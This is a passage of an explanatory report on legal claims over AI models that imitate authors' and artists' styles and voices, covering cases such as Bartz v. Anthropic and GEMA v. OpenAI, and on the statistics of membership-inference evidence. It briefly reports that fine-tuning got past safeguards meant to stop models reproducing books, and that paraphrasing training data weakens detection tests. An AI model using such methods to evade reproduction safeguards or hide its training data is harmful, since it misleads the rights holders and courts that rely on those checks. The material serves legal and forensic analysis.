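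Indian courts have acted faster, mostly through interim orders made before a full trial. In July 2024, the Bombay High Court ordered several companies to stop offering AI tools that imitated the singer Arijit Singh. It objected to the tools as well as the recordings people made with them. Such orders can stop a service quickly, but they are weak guides to how a court would weigh disputed technical evidence.

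The case closest to the novelist's came before the Beijing Internet Court in April 2024. A voice actor had recorded audiobooks for a company, which passed her recordings to a software developer. The developer used them to make a synthetic voice, which she later heard in other people's videos. The court found that listeners could recognise her and ordered two companies to pay her 250,000 yuan, then about $35,000. It held that owning the recordings did not give the audiobook company the right to let someone else make an AI version of her voice.

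## Legal claims over copied works and imitated style

The novelist usually can't sue over an imitation of her prose style, though she may be able to sue over an imitation of her speaking voice. Copyright covers particular works but leaves anyone free to use their style, so a claim over a clone of her writing has to rest on something else the company did.

### What copyright covers

American copyright law protects original expression but not ideas, concepts or methods, and courts treat a general style much like an idea. If the first person to write spare, quiet sentences about fishing villages owned that style, every later writer would need permission to use it. Even a perfect stylometric match between a cloning service's text and a novelist's books therefore does not prove infringement.

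She has three other ways to bring a claim, and each calls for different evidence.

| Basis of the claim | What she has to prove | What she doesn't have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The company copied her books to train a model | Her books were in the training files, and this company copied them | That the output resembles her work |
| The output contains her protected expression | The output copies sentences, or characters and plot in enough detail | That anyone meant to imitate her |
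| The company used her name to sell the service | Commercial use of her name without consent | That the model trained on her books |

Style can't always be separated from expression. In 1987 a federal court in New York ruled for the artist Saul Steinberg over a film poster that resembled his *New Yorker* cover showing a New Yorker's view of the world. The judge called style "one ingredient of expression", but the poster had also copied the cover's layout and details of its buildings. The illustrator's expert should therefore look for covers from the service that share a composition with one of her paintings, as well as covers that only resemble her work in style.

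The law is similarly unclear for fiction. In October 2025 another New York judge allowed authors including George R. R. Martin to pursue a claim that ChatGPT's detailed summaries of their books were too similar to the originals. A page from the writing service could infringe without repeating any of the novelist's sentences if it reused her characters and events closely enough. Evidence that the model was trained on her books helps with such a claim, because it makes an accidental resemblance much less plausible.

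### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors, led by the thriller writer Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic over books it had used to train its Claude models. They didn't allege that Claude had given users infringing text. They had to prove that the models were trained on their books and that Anthropic was responsible. Whether Claude's output resembled their writing, or Anthropic meant to imitate anyone in particular, was irrelevant.

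Anthropic relied on fair use, the American defence that allows some copying without the copyright holder's permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use. He also approved of Anthropic's buying print books, cutting off their bindings and scanning them. But he refused to excuse the pirated copies Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, his figures were at least five million books from LibGen and two million from another pirate collection.

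Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that Alsup's decision rested entirely on documents and company admissions, with no technical analysis of the model's behavior. Alsup assumed the authors were right that the trained models retained compressed copies of their books. He still ruled for Anthropic on training, partly because its software stopped infringing text from reaching users.

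Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. The settlement does not resolve claims over Claude's output, and because of it no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning in that case. Other writers, including the journalist John Carreyrou, have sued Anthropic and five other companies in a single suit. A judge has told them to bring separate suits, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*, so they will have to prove what each company did.

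How a company got the books could matter a great deal to the novelist. An invoice for her e-books would help her prove training, but it would also help the company show that it hadn't pirated them. Alsup's approval covered buying and scanning print books, so the company would still have to deal with any licence terms that came with the e-books.

She may also have no admissions from the company to rely on. Ertan and colleagues expect technical evidence to matter more in such disputes, but they found that nine membership tests became much weaker when a developer fine-tuned on paraphrases instead of the originals. Paraphrasing may hide the training without removing the legal problem, because the company would normally have to copy her books to paraphrase them.

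### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case brought by thirteen authors against Meta. Nobody seriously disputed that Meta had downloaded their books from pirate libraries and trained its Llama models on them. The parties argued over the effect on the authors' market, partly on the basis of technical tests. Even prompts designed to extract the books got Llama to produce no more than about 50 words from any of them.

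Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors offered almost no evidence of market harm. But he accepted the theory of market dilution, in which a model harms authors by flooding the market with competing books that copy none of their sentences. The ruling bound only those thirteen authors, and it left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

Chakrabarty and colleagues explain that the judge also set out what authors in future cases would need to show. They would need to address whether the system can produce competing books now or in the near future, and whether those books compete in the same market as their own. They would also need to address how many sales those books displace, whether that number is likely to grow, and how the threat would differ if developers weren't allowed to copy the authors' books.

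The US Copyright Office takes a similar view of dilution, though it calls the idea "uncharted territory". It also considers fine-tuning harder to defend than general training, because fine-tuning usually narrows what a model can do and may bring its purpose closer to that of the original work.

### Evidence from author-specific fine-tuning

Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, argue that their reader experiment is relevant to all of Chhabria's questions. Readers preferred the fine-tuned models' excerpts to those of hired imitators, and the models cost far less. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on one author's collected works shouldn't be fair use if people use the model to emulate that author. They consider the fair use case stronger for general models, which have many uses that don't threaten any particular author. They also cite a *New York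 Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI's.

Chhabria suggested that famous authors with loyal readers, such as Agatha Christie, would lose little, and that newcomers were at greater risk. Chakrabarty and colleagues disagree. They argue that if an author's value lies in a distinctive voice, a model that reproduces it could compete with even a well-known author.

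The opposing argument is that this competition is lawful. A thousand people could read Barbara Cartland and write romance novels like hers without infringing anything. Alsup compared the authors' complaint about competing works to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many books. He thought copyright doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria thought the comparison was poor because no schoolchild can produce millions of books.

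Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that the imitators of Cartland would be acting lawfully, but they argue that a human reader can learn from a book without copying it, whereas a developer can't. On this view, the harm from competition counts only because it follows from the earlier copying. That seems right as far as it goes, but it makes Chhabria's last question important, because the writing service could compete without copying her books by training on imitations written by hired writers. At the rate Chakrabarty and colleagues paid, a thousand of these would cost $75,000, compared with a median of $81 for a clone and its output. The copying may therefore explain why the competition is so cheap more than why it is possible.

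The experiment also didn't directly measure lost sales. Readers judged short excerpts without knowing which were machine-written, and bought nothing. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that a label might change readers' preferences, although a low price could still attract buyers. The novelist would have a better case if she had the service's own figures, such as how many subscribers used "her" voice and how many books they published with it, and could show that her sales fell while those of comparable authors did not.

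Ross Intelligence trained a rival search tool on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. On September 29, 2026, an appeals court upheld a ruling that this infringed copyright, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). The training claim and Ross's aim of competing with Westlaw were important in the case, but Thomson Reuters did not have to show that Ross wrote like Westlaw's editors. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The novelist's lawyer would still cite it, because a service that sells her style to other writers is closer to a direct competitor than a general chatbot is.

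### Andersen v. Stability AI

The main American case brought by artists began in January 2023, when the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued the makers of several image generators, including Stability AI and Midjourney. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the first complaint that October. He let Andersen's claim over training continue, and she could support it at that stage with a search showing her work in LAION, the public image collection behind Stable Diffusion. The other two artists' copyright claims failed because they hadn't registered copyrights in their works. The illustrator should check her own registrations before paying for any tests.

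More artists joined, and in August 2024 Orrick allowed the main copyright claims in a new complaint to proceed. The artists argued that the models contain compressed copies of their pictures. They cited research that had extracted training images, pictures generated from prompts containing their names, and a boast by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file. Orrick decided only that these allegations were plausible enough to investigate.

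The resemblance and aim claims matter more to another part of the case. Midjourney's chief executive had published a list of more than 4,700 artists whose styles its product could imitate, including some of the artists in the lawsuit. Orrick let them argue that the list falsely suggested they endorsed Midjourney. He also allowed a claim over trade dress, meaning a distinctive look by which buyers recognise a product's source. This is about as close as American law gets to protecting an artist's style, but the artists will have to define the look precisely and show that buyers associate it with them. The case appears not to have reached trial by early December 2026.

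### Whether a model's weights hold copies

In November 2025, two European courts, sitting within a week of each other, considered whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. If it does, anyone who hosts or distributes the model may be copying the works again, even if the training took place in another country. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and publishers, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics.

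| | Getty Images v. Stability AI (London) | GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich) |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Millions of photographs | Lyrics of nine well-known German songs |
| Evidence of training | Getty dropped this claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK | OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics |
| Claimant's position on the weights | They hold no copies, but making them would have been infringement in the UK | They hold the lyrics in a form that users can retrieve |
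| Evidence from the output | Getty dropped its copyright claim over outputs after Stability blocked the prompts | Simple requests produced largely accurate lyrics |
| Ruling on the weights | Not an infringing copy | The memorised lyrics are copies |

Getty had given up much of its case before Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). The remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into Britain in the form of its model, Stable Diffusion. She accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy. But as Wilkins (2025) explains in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, it must have contained a copy of the work at some point, and she found that Stable Diffusion never had.

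Getty won a small part of its trademark claim. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes put a Getty or iStock watermark on their pictures, which the judge attributed to memorisation and overfitting, according to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*. The watermarks were good evidence that the model had trained on watermarked photographs, but they didn't identify which ones.

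The Munich court compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's replies and found that the model had memorised the texts, because the matches were too long and complex to be coincidence. It also held OpenAI responsible for the output, rejecting the argument that the user who typed the request was to blame. GEMA therefore had to prove that the lyrics were copied and that OpenAI was responsible, but not that OpenAI meant to imitate any songwriter.

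The two rulings conflict less than they seem. Getty never argued that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs, whereas GEMA showed the court lyrics that ChatGPT had produced. A model that recites the novelist's third book would be closer to the Munich case, and one that only writes in her style would be closer to the London one. Liu and colleagues treat the recall of long passages in the Murakami experiment as evidence that weights store copies. They argue that this recall also undermines American rulings that relied on companies' safeguards against reproducing books, because fine-tuning bypassed those safeguards.

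Neither European case is over. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025, when a judge said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the main question is whether an infringing copy has to contain a copy of the work. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* discusses the hearing, which was due at the Court of Appeal in the week of November 9, 2026. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

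OpenAI's appeal against the Munich ruling is also pending. In July 2026 the same court ruled largely for GEMA in a second case, against Suno over six songs. That ruling isn't final either. Suno denied copying the songs directly but admitted using at least one, "Forever Young", during development, the German music site laut.de reports in *KI-Urteil* (2026). An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Such liability would help an author whose sentences appear in the output, but not one whose style alone is imitated.

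Where a clone is trained could decide where the author can sue. For example, a developer in London might upload eight novels to a fine-tuning service whose computers are in Virginia. The novelist's lawyer would therefore want the server location from the job records and proof of where the developer first copied the books.

### Grammarly and the use of writers' names

In August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly introduced "Expert Review", which gave paying customers AI-generated comments linked to well-known writers. The journalist Julia Angwin learned from another journalist's report that she was one of the experts, and she sued Grammarly's owner on March 11, 2026. According to her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), the tool displayed the message "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and put her name beside suggestions such as "Lead with personal stake".

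Angwin relies on the right of publicity in California and New York, and on a claim that the company profited unfairly from her name. She doesn't bring a copyright claim. Her main evidence is therefore screenshots. She alleges that Grammarly analysed her published work to produce the advice, but she doesn't need to prove that it fine-tuned a model on that work.

She doesn't have to show that the imitation was good either, because part of her complaint is that she might disagree with the advice and that users could blame her for it. It is unusually easy to support the claim that the tool was aimed at her, because the product displayed her name. Showing that Grammarly is responsible is straightforward because it ran the tool. The company could still argue that it told users she wasn't involved by using the words "inspired by". Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using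 academics’ identities* reports that the company has withdrawn the feature. There appears to have been no ruling on the claims as of early December 2026.

The writing service avoided this problem by selling its "literary voice" under an invented name. Invented names didn't protect Lovo, but New York's statute covers the speaking voice and doesn't mention writing style. The novelist would have a better claim if the company's advertisements named her or told customers which author the voice imitated. If her name appeared only in a hidden prompt, the prompt would be good evidence that the company meant to copy her, but a court might not regard it as using her name for trade.

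## Judging how strong the evidence is

The tests give the novelist's expert scores, ranks and documents, and a court will want to know how strongly these support the novelist's accusation. The expert can express the strength of a finding as a likelihood ratio, but converting that ratio into a probability of guilt requires a starting probability, which no test provides.

### From a flag to a probability

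The Error Zone test caught 17.6% of the excerpts used to fine-tune a Llama-2 model with LoRA, at a false positive rate of 1%. If those rates held for whole models, a positive result would be 17.6 times as probable for a clone as for an innocent model. Under Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after the test}=\text{odds before the test}\times\text{likelihood ratio}.$$

Suppose 1 in 100 suspected models is a clone, so the odds before the test are 1 to 99. A positive result raises them to 17.6 to 99, a probability of about 15%. Among 10,000 suspected models, the test would flag about 18 of the 100 clones and 99 of the 9,900 other models, so most of the flags would be false.

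A negative result has a ratio of

$$\frac{1-0.176}{1-0.01}\approx 0.83,$$

which lowers the probability from 1% to 0.83%. Even if the chance had been 50% beforehand, it would fall only to 45%. A company that passes this test has hardly cleared itself, because the test misses more than four clones in five.

The 1 in 100 figure is an illustration, since nobody knows what share of suspected services run clones. If other evidence had already put the probability at 50%, the same flag would raise it to 95%. In an American civil case, the claimant normally has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. Starting from 1 in 100, that requires a likelihood ratio above 99.

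The example also simplifies the test. Ilić and colleagues measured their rates on single 128-token passages, so the ratio of 17.6 applies only to whether one passage was in the training set. The expert has to measure the rates for whole models separately, using test clones and blind models.

A stricter threshold makes a flag stronger evidence but rarer. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same test caught 4.3% of the training passages, so it flagged them 43 times as often as outside passages. That ratio is uncertain because it rests on only ten false alarms among 10,000 outside passages. Chance alone could put the true ratio anywhere from about 23 to 90.

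### How forensic examiners report a ratio

Forensic examiners in much of Europe report the ratio and leave the starting probability to the court, which has heard the other evidence. In its 2015 guideline, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes suggests verbal labels for ranges of the ratio. A ratio from 2 to 10 is "weak support", one from 10 to 100 is "moderate support", and "strong support" starts at 1,000. On that scale, the ratio of 17.6 is moderate support for the accusation, even though the accusation would probably be false if 1 in 100 suspected models were clones.

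A ratio is only as reliable as the data used to calculate it. In 2010 an English appeal court overturned a murder conviction after a footwear examiner had calculated a ratio from incomplete figures on how common the shoe was and left the calculation out of his report. Unlike the examiner, the novelist's expert can produce the missing data by training more test models. The expert should still report every rate used and how many models it came from.

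### Combining findings

Ratios multiply only if the findings are independent once it is settled whether the model is a clone. Otherwise the second ratio has to take account of the first finding $E_1$:

$$\mathrm{LR}(E_1,E_2)=\mathrm{LR}(E_1)\times\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,\text{clone})}{P(E_2\mid E_1,\text{innocent})}.$$

Two membership tests that compare a suspect model with the same base model tend to make the same mistakes, so multiplying their likelihood ratios can overstate the evidence. Suppose each test flags 17.6% of clones and 1% of other models. If both tests flag the same 14% of clones and the same 0.5% of other models, the likelihood ratio for a double flag is 28, which raises a 1% prior probability that the model is a clone to 22%. Multiplying the tests' separate ratios would give 310 and a probability of 76%.

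Most of Ilić and colleagues' false positives were passages that the reference model predicted unusually badly, which made an ordinary prediction by the fine-tuned model look like memorization. The same passages could produce false positives in any other test that uses that reference model.

Many passages by one author cause the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose 10 of the novelist's 100 passages are flagged. Multiplying 17.6 for each flagged passage by 0.83 for each of the other 90 gives a ratio of about 190,000. Leaving out the unflagged passages would wrongly raise it to nearly three trillion. Even 190,000 is far too high if the base model simply predicts her prose badly, because all ten flags would then have the same cause.

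Treating all the related tests as one test is safer. The expert fixes a rule for combining the scores, then applies it to models with a known history. If the rule flags 45 of 60 test clones and none of 60 blind models, the detection rate is 75%, but the false positive rate could still be as high as about 5%. Dividing 75% by 5% gives a cautious likelihood ratio of 15. Training those 120 models would cost about $10,000 at the median price Chakrabarty and colleagues paid.

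Findings from different kinds of source combine better. For example, whatever makes a model predict the novelist's prose well doesn't affect whether an invoice for her e-books exists. But the court may have already used the resemblance that first made her suspicious to set the starting probability. If so, the expert's style score mostly measures that resemblance again.

### Testing many models or authors

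An investigator who tests 100 innocent services at a false positive rate of 1% has a 63% chance of flagging at least one. At the same rate, comparing one innocent service with 1,000 authors would produce about ten false matches. Keeping the chance of any false flag among 100 services near 1% requires a false positive rate of about 0.01% per service. Ilić and colleagues' 10,000 outside passages would produce an average of one false alarm at 0.01%, which is far too few to measure that rate.

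Running several tests on one service raises the chance of a false positive. If nine independent tests each have a 1% false positive rate, there is an 8.6% chance that at least one will flag a model that isn't a clone. An expert who runs all nine and reports only the strongest result makes the evidence look more reliable than it is, so the expert's report should list every test, reference model and threshold tried.

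A wide search is still useful for finding suspects. The expert can run it on half of the novelist's passages and keep the other half for a single preplanned test of whichever service stands out. This removes lucky hits on particular passages but not an error that affects all her writing, so the follow-up also needs another kind of evidence.

### When the training text had been paraphrased

Error rates from cooperative experiments may not hold when the accused has a reason to hide evidence. In the setting Ertan and colleagues study, a prosecutor who has a text and can query the model claims that the developer trained on that text. The developer may have reworded its training data without changing the meaning. The judge can't see that data and has to decide by checking whether a test score exceeds a fixed threshold. The researchers argue that such a test is reliable evidence only if rewording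 the data doesn't change the verdict.

One study fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on five collections of text and ran nine tests. One of the tests, a control based on word counts, scored close to chance, so differences in date or subject don't explain the other results.

The best test compared the model's predictions with a reference model's. For LoRA models, its results ranged across the five collections as follows.

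| Training text | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Ratio for a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.84–0.92 | 12–20% | 12–20 |
| Paraphrases | 0.67–0.75 | 3–8% | 3–8 |

The models trained on paraphrases did at least as well on questions about the material, so they had still learned from it. Full fine-tuning was easier to detect, with AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 even after paraphrasing. Ertan and colleagues still argue that rewording moves the scores enough to make any fixed threshold unreliable. They conclude that membership tests are insufficient on their own, though not useless.

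That conclusion seems right, but rewording affects positive and negative results differently. It makes a guilty developer's clone harder to catch, but it shouldn't cause the test to flag innocent models, so a positive result keeps some value. On one collection, the test caught 19% of the original texts and 7% of the paraphrased ones. If half of guilty developers paraphrased, the test would catch 13% overall, and a flag would have a likelihood ratio of 13. A negative result, which is already weak evidence, would become weaker.

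The experiment may also make detection look harder than it would be in the novelist's case. It used a different, larger model as the reference, though the base model is usually a better one. It also tested detection without access to the fine-tuning data, whereas a judge might be able to order inspection of a small fine-tuning set.

### What American courts ask of an expert

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. The Court suggested asking whether a method is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, what standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it.

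Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the requirements for expert testimony, and its current wording took effect in December 2023 (DiCello Levitt, *Unpacking Rule Changes on Expert Testimony*). The side calling the expert has to show that it is "more likely than not" that the expert's knowledge will help the court, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the opinion applies those methods reliably to the case.

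The novelist's expert is most likely to fail the last requirement. A test can be reliable on news articles but of little use on a novel, and a reliable measure of style can't support an opinion about training. The committee that drafted the amendment was worried about overstatement. According to the Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments to the Federal Rules*, the committee used its commentary to tell forensic experts who rely on subjective methods to avoid claiming "absolute or one hundred percent certainty", or even "a reasonable degree of scientific certainty".

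State courts have their own rules. California courts, where David Greene's case is now, ask whether scientists in the field generally accept a new technique. That could be a harder test for a membership method published this year, however low its error rates.

A separate proposal, Rule 707, would cover machine output that a party presents without an expert, but it isn't in force. The committee published a draft for comment in August 2025, then decided in May 2026 not to recommend it. Furman (2026), the committee's chair, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the members rewrote the draft and wanted technology experts to examine it in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials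 as "inching toward mothballing" the project, and a symposium on whether the rule is needed was scheduled for October.

This has limited effect on the novelist's expert, because Rule 702 already applies when a testifying expert relies on an AI tool. The rule would not apply if the novelist herself told the jury that a chatbot had named her as the writer of the service's pages. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) presents law professor Jeffrey Bellin's proposal to treat an AI's statement as hearsay, like a remark by someone who isn't in court. The committee thought the hearsay rule was a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

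The rewritten draft is still a useful checklist. Under it, judges would ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, validation studies showing that it has a low error rate could make up for the lack of an explanation. Furman's example of AI output is a program that compares two works of art for similarity, so the illustrator's expert should expect these questions too.

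### The novelist's findings

Suppose the investigation goes well for the novelist. The company has handed over its model and some purchase records under a court order, but says it deleted the training files. The findings below are hypothetical.

| Finding | Explanation it makes unlikely | Explanation it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| On scenes from the ninth novel, the service's pages are as close to her writing as test clones usually get, and prompted models hardly ever get that close | Careful instructions to a general model | Training on her imitators |
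| The model's weights differ from the base model's by a low-rank change | An unmodified general model | Fine-tuning on other people's work |
| She ranks first among 100 comparable authors for gain per token | Fine-tuning on literary fiction in general | Training on her imitators, or recall of books the base model already knew |
| The gain is 0.14 on her published novels and 0.09 on the ninth | Training only on imitations of her style | Recall by the base model, or differences between a draft and a finished book |
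| Her eighth novel, published after the base model's cut-off, gains far more than the ninth and than other novels from the same months | Recall by the base model | Training on close paraphrases, or on another clone's output |
| The company bought all eight e-books a week before the fine-tuning job | Her books reaching the company by accident | Buying them to brief hired imitators |

The three findings about gain all come from the same pair of models, so the expert should calibrate them together and report one ratio. The invoice is a different kind of evidence, and it is the best evidence here that the company was targeting her, which the gain on her eighth novel can't show.

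The ratio also depends on the rival explanation. If 60% of models fine-tuned on her books wrote pages this close to hers, compared with 50% of those fine-tuned on imitations and 2% of prompted models, the style finding would have a ratio of 30 against prompting and only 1.2 against imitations. A single ratio for "clone or not" would have to average the two rivals, giving 2.3 if the court thought them equally likely. The expert should therefore report a separate ratio for each rival.

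### A model trained on another clone's output

The table does not rule out one case that is hard to classify. A second company could subscribe to an existing clone of the novelist, generate a few hundred thousand words and fine-tune its own model on them. This is a form of distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the output of a "teacher". The second company may never have opened one of her books, and if it bought the generated text from someone else, it may not even know whom the text imitates.

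The student's output could resemble her writing as closely as the first clone's does. Her new prose would become more predictable to the student, so user inference would tend to flag it. The difference in predictability between her published and unpublished novels should shrink, unless the first clone reproduced passages from her books and the student learned them.

*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation (2025)* counts the teacher's training data as the student's too, because the student absorbs knowledge derived from it. This definition is convenient for measuring privacy leaks, but a court deciding who copied the novelist's books needn't accept it. It would be more accurate to say that the first company trained a model on her books and the second trained on that model's output.

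The original data can still leave a trace. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) examined a method in which the student writes its own text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, while the teacher has access to extra records. Ordinary loss tests on fixed answers often missed those records. Tests on fresh text from the student revealed more when they compared the student's probabilities with those of similar models trained without the records. A subscriber who receives only finished text from the first service couldn't train a student this way, so the result may not carry over.

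If the writing service had watermarked the first clone's output, it could more easily prove that the second company trained on it. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting (2026)* builds on earlier findings that watermarked text from a teacher leaves a detectable signature in a student. The signature would identify only the service as the source, so the novelist would still have to prove what the service itself had trained on. Account logs showing that one customer generated 300,000 words in "her" voice over a weekend might link the second company to the service just as well, and would require less mathematics.

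Without a mark or logs, her expert can fine-tune some test models on her books and others on text from a test clone, then see which group the suspect model resembles. If the two groups overlap, the expert has to report that either kind of training could explain the suspect model.

### Wording the conclusion

On the findings in the table, the expert could defend a conclusion like this:

> The combined results are at least 15 times as likely if this model was fine-tuned on the claimant's published novels, or on text very close to them, as they would be if it was fine-tuned on imitations of her style. I estimated this from 60 test models of each kind. Instructions to an unmodified general model cannot explain the results, because this model's weights have changed. I cannot rule out that it was trained on the output of another model that had learned from her books. My tests do not show which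 novels were used, what else was in the training set or who trained the model.

The conclusion includes a ratio, the alternative and the source of the number. The ratio of 15 is the cautious figure from the earlier calculation, and it is based on the assumption that the innocent test models were trained on imitations. If they were trained on other novelists' work instead, the expert would have to reword the conclusion or train new test models.

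A version that overstates the same evidence might read:

> I am 99% certain that the company cloned the claimant. The model's style matches hers, which proves it was trained on all eight of her novels.

The 99% is a probability of guilt, which the expert can't calculate without a starting probability. The expert may also have misread a 1% false positive rate. A test that wrongly flags one innocent model in 100 isn't necessarily right about 99 of every 100 models it flags. The second sentence treats resemblance as proof of training, but the findings don't establish that all eight books were in the training set. The forensic firm in Greene's case also leapt from similarity scores to confidence about training.

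### The cost of a false accusation

A wrongly accused company can lose customers long before a court hears the case, and a negative test result with a ratio of 0.83 is too weak to persuade anyone that it is innocent. Its best defence may be to let a neutral expert search its training files, but this is expensive for a small developer and can't be done if the files weren't kept.

Individuals can suffer too. When OpenAI withdrew its Sky voice, the actress who recorded it lost her place in the product. A novelist who has read another writer's books for twenty years might write like that writer without using a model, and readers could accuse her of publishing a clone's work.

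How strong the evidence must be therefore depends on what the novelist plans to do with it. A 15% chance is ample reason to send the company a private letter asking it to preserve its records, since the letter does little harm to an innocent company. It is far too low for a public accusation, which would be false about 85 times in 100 and could get her sued for defamation.
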